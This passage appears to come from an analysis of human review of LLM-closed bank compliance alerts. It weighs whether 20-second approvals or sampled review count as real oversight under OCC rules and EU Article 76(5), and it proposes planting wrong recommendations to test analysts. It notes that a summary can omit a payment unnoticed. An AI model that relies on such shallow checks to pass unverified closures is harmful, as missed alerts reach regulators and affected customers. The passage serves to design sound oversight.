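None of the US and EU rules in the table sets a minimum time per case, and 20 seconds can be enough. For example, if ordinary code has already compared the dates of birth, the analyst only has to decide whether two family names are different. All the evidence fits on one screen, and a trained analyst may need ten seconds. If the bank planted 100 wrong recommendations among these alerts and the analyst overruled 90, the bank would have good evidence to show an examiner that she has the information and capacity to review them.

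Twenty seconds is much harder to defend for an alert that rests on a year of payments. The approver would have time to read the summary and perhaps follow one link, but not to find a payment that the LLM left out. Two minutes might not help much either, if she spent them rereading the summary.

It is less clear what would happen if the bank reviewed only a sample. The analyst could spend ten minutes on each of seven closures and let the other 193 go through unread. This would take about as long as approving all 200 at 20 seconds each, and it would probably teach the bank more about the LLM's mistakes. But under Article 76(5) the 193 closures would have had no human intervention, so the bank could not do this with matches on new customers. Under the OCC's framework, the bank would have replaced approval with monitoring, which may call for tighter limits on what the LLM can close.

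For most other alerts, the US and EU rules in the table do not require a person to approve each closure, so the bank is free to choose the sample. That freedom carries a risk, as the New York bank's case shows. The OCC objected that some of the alerts the bank's system had closed should have gone to further review. An analyst's 20-second approval of the same closures would not protect a bank from that objection.
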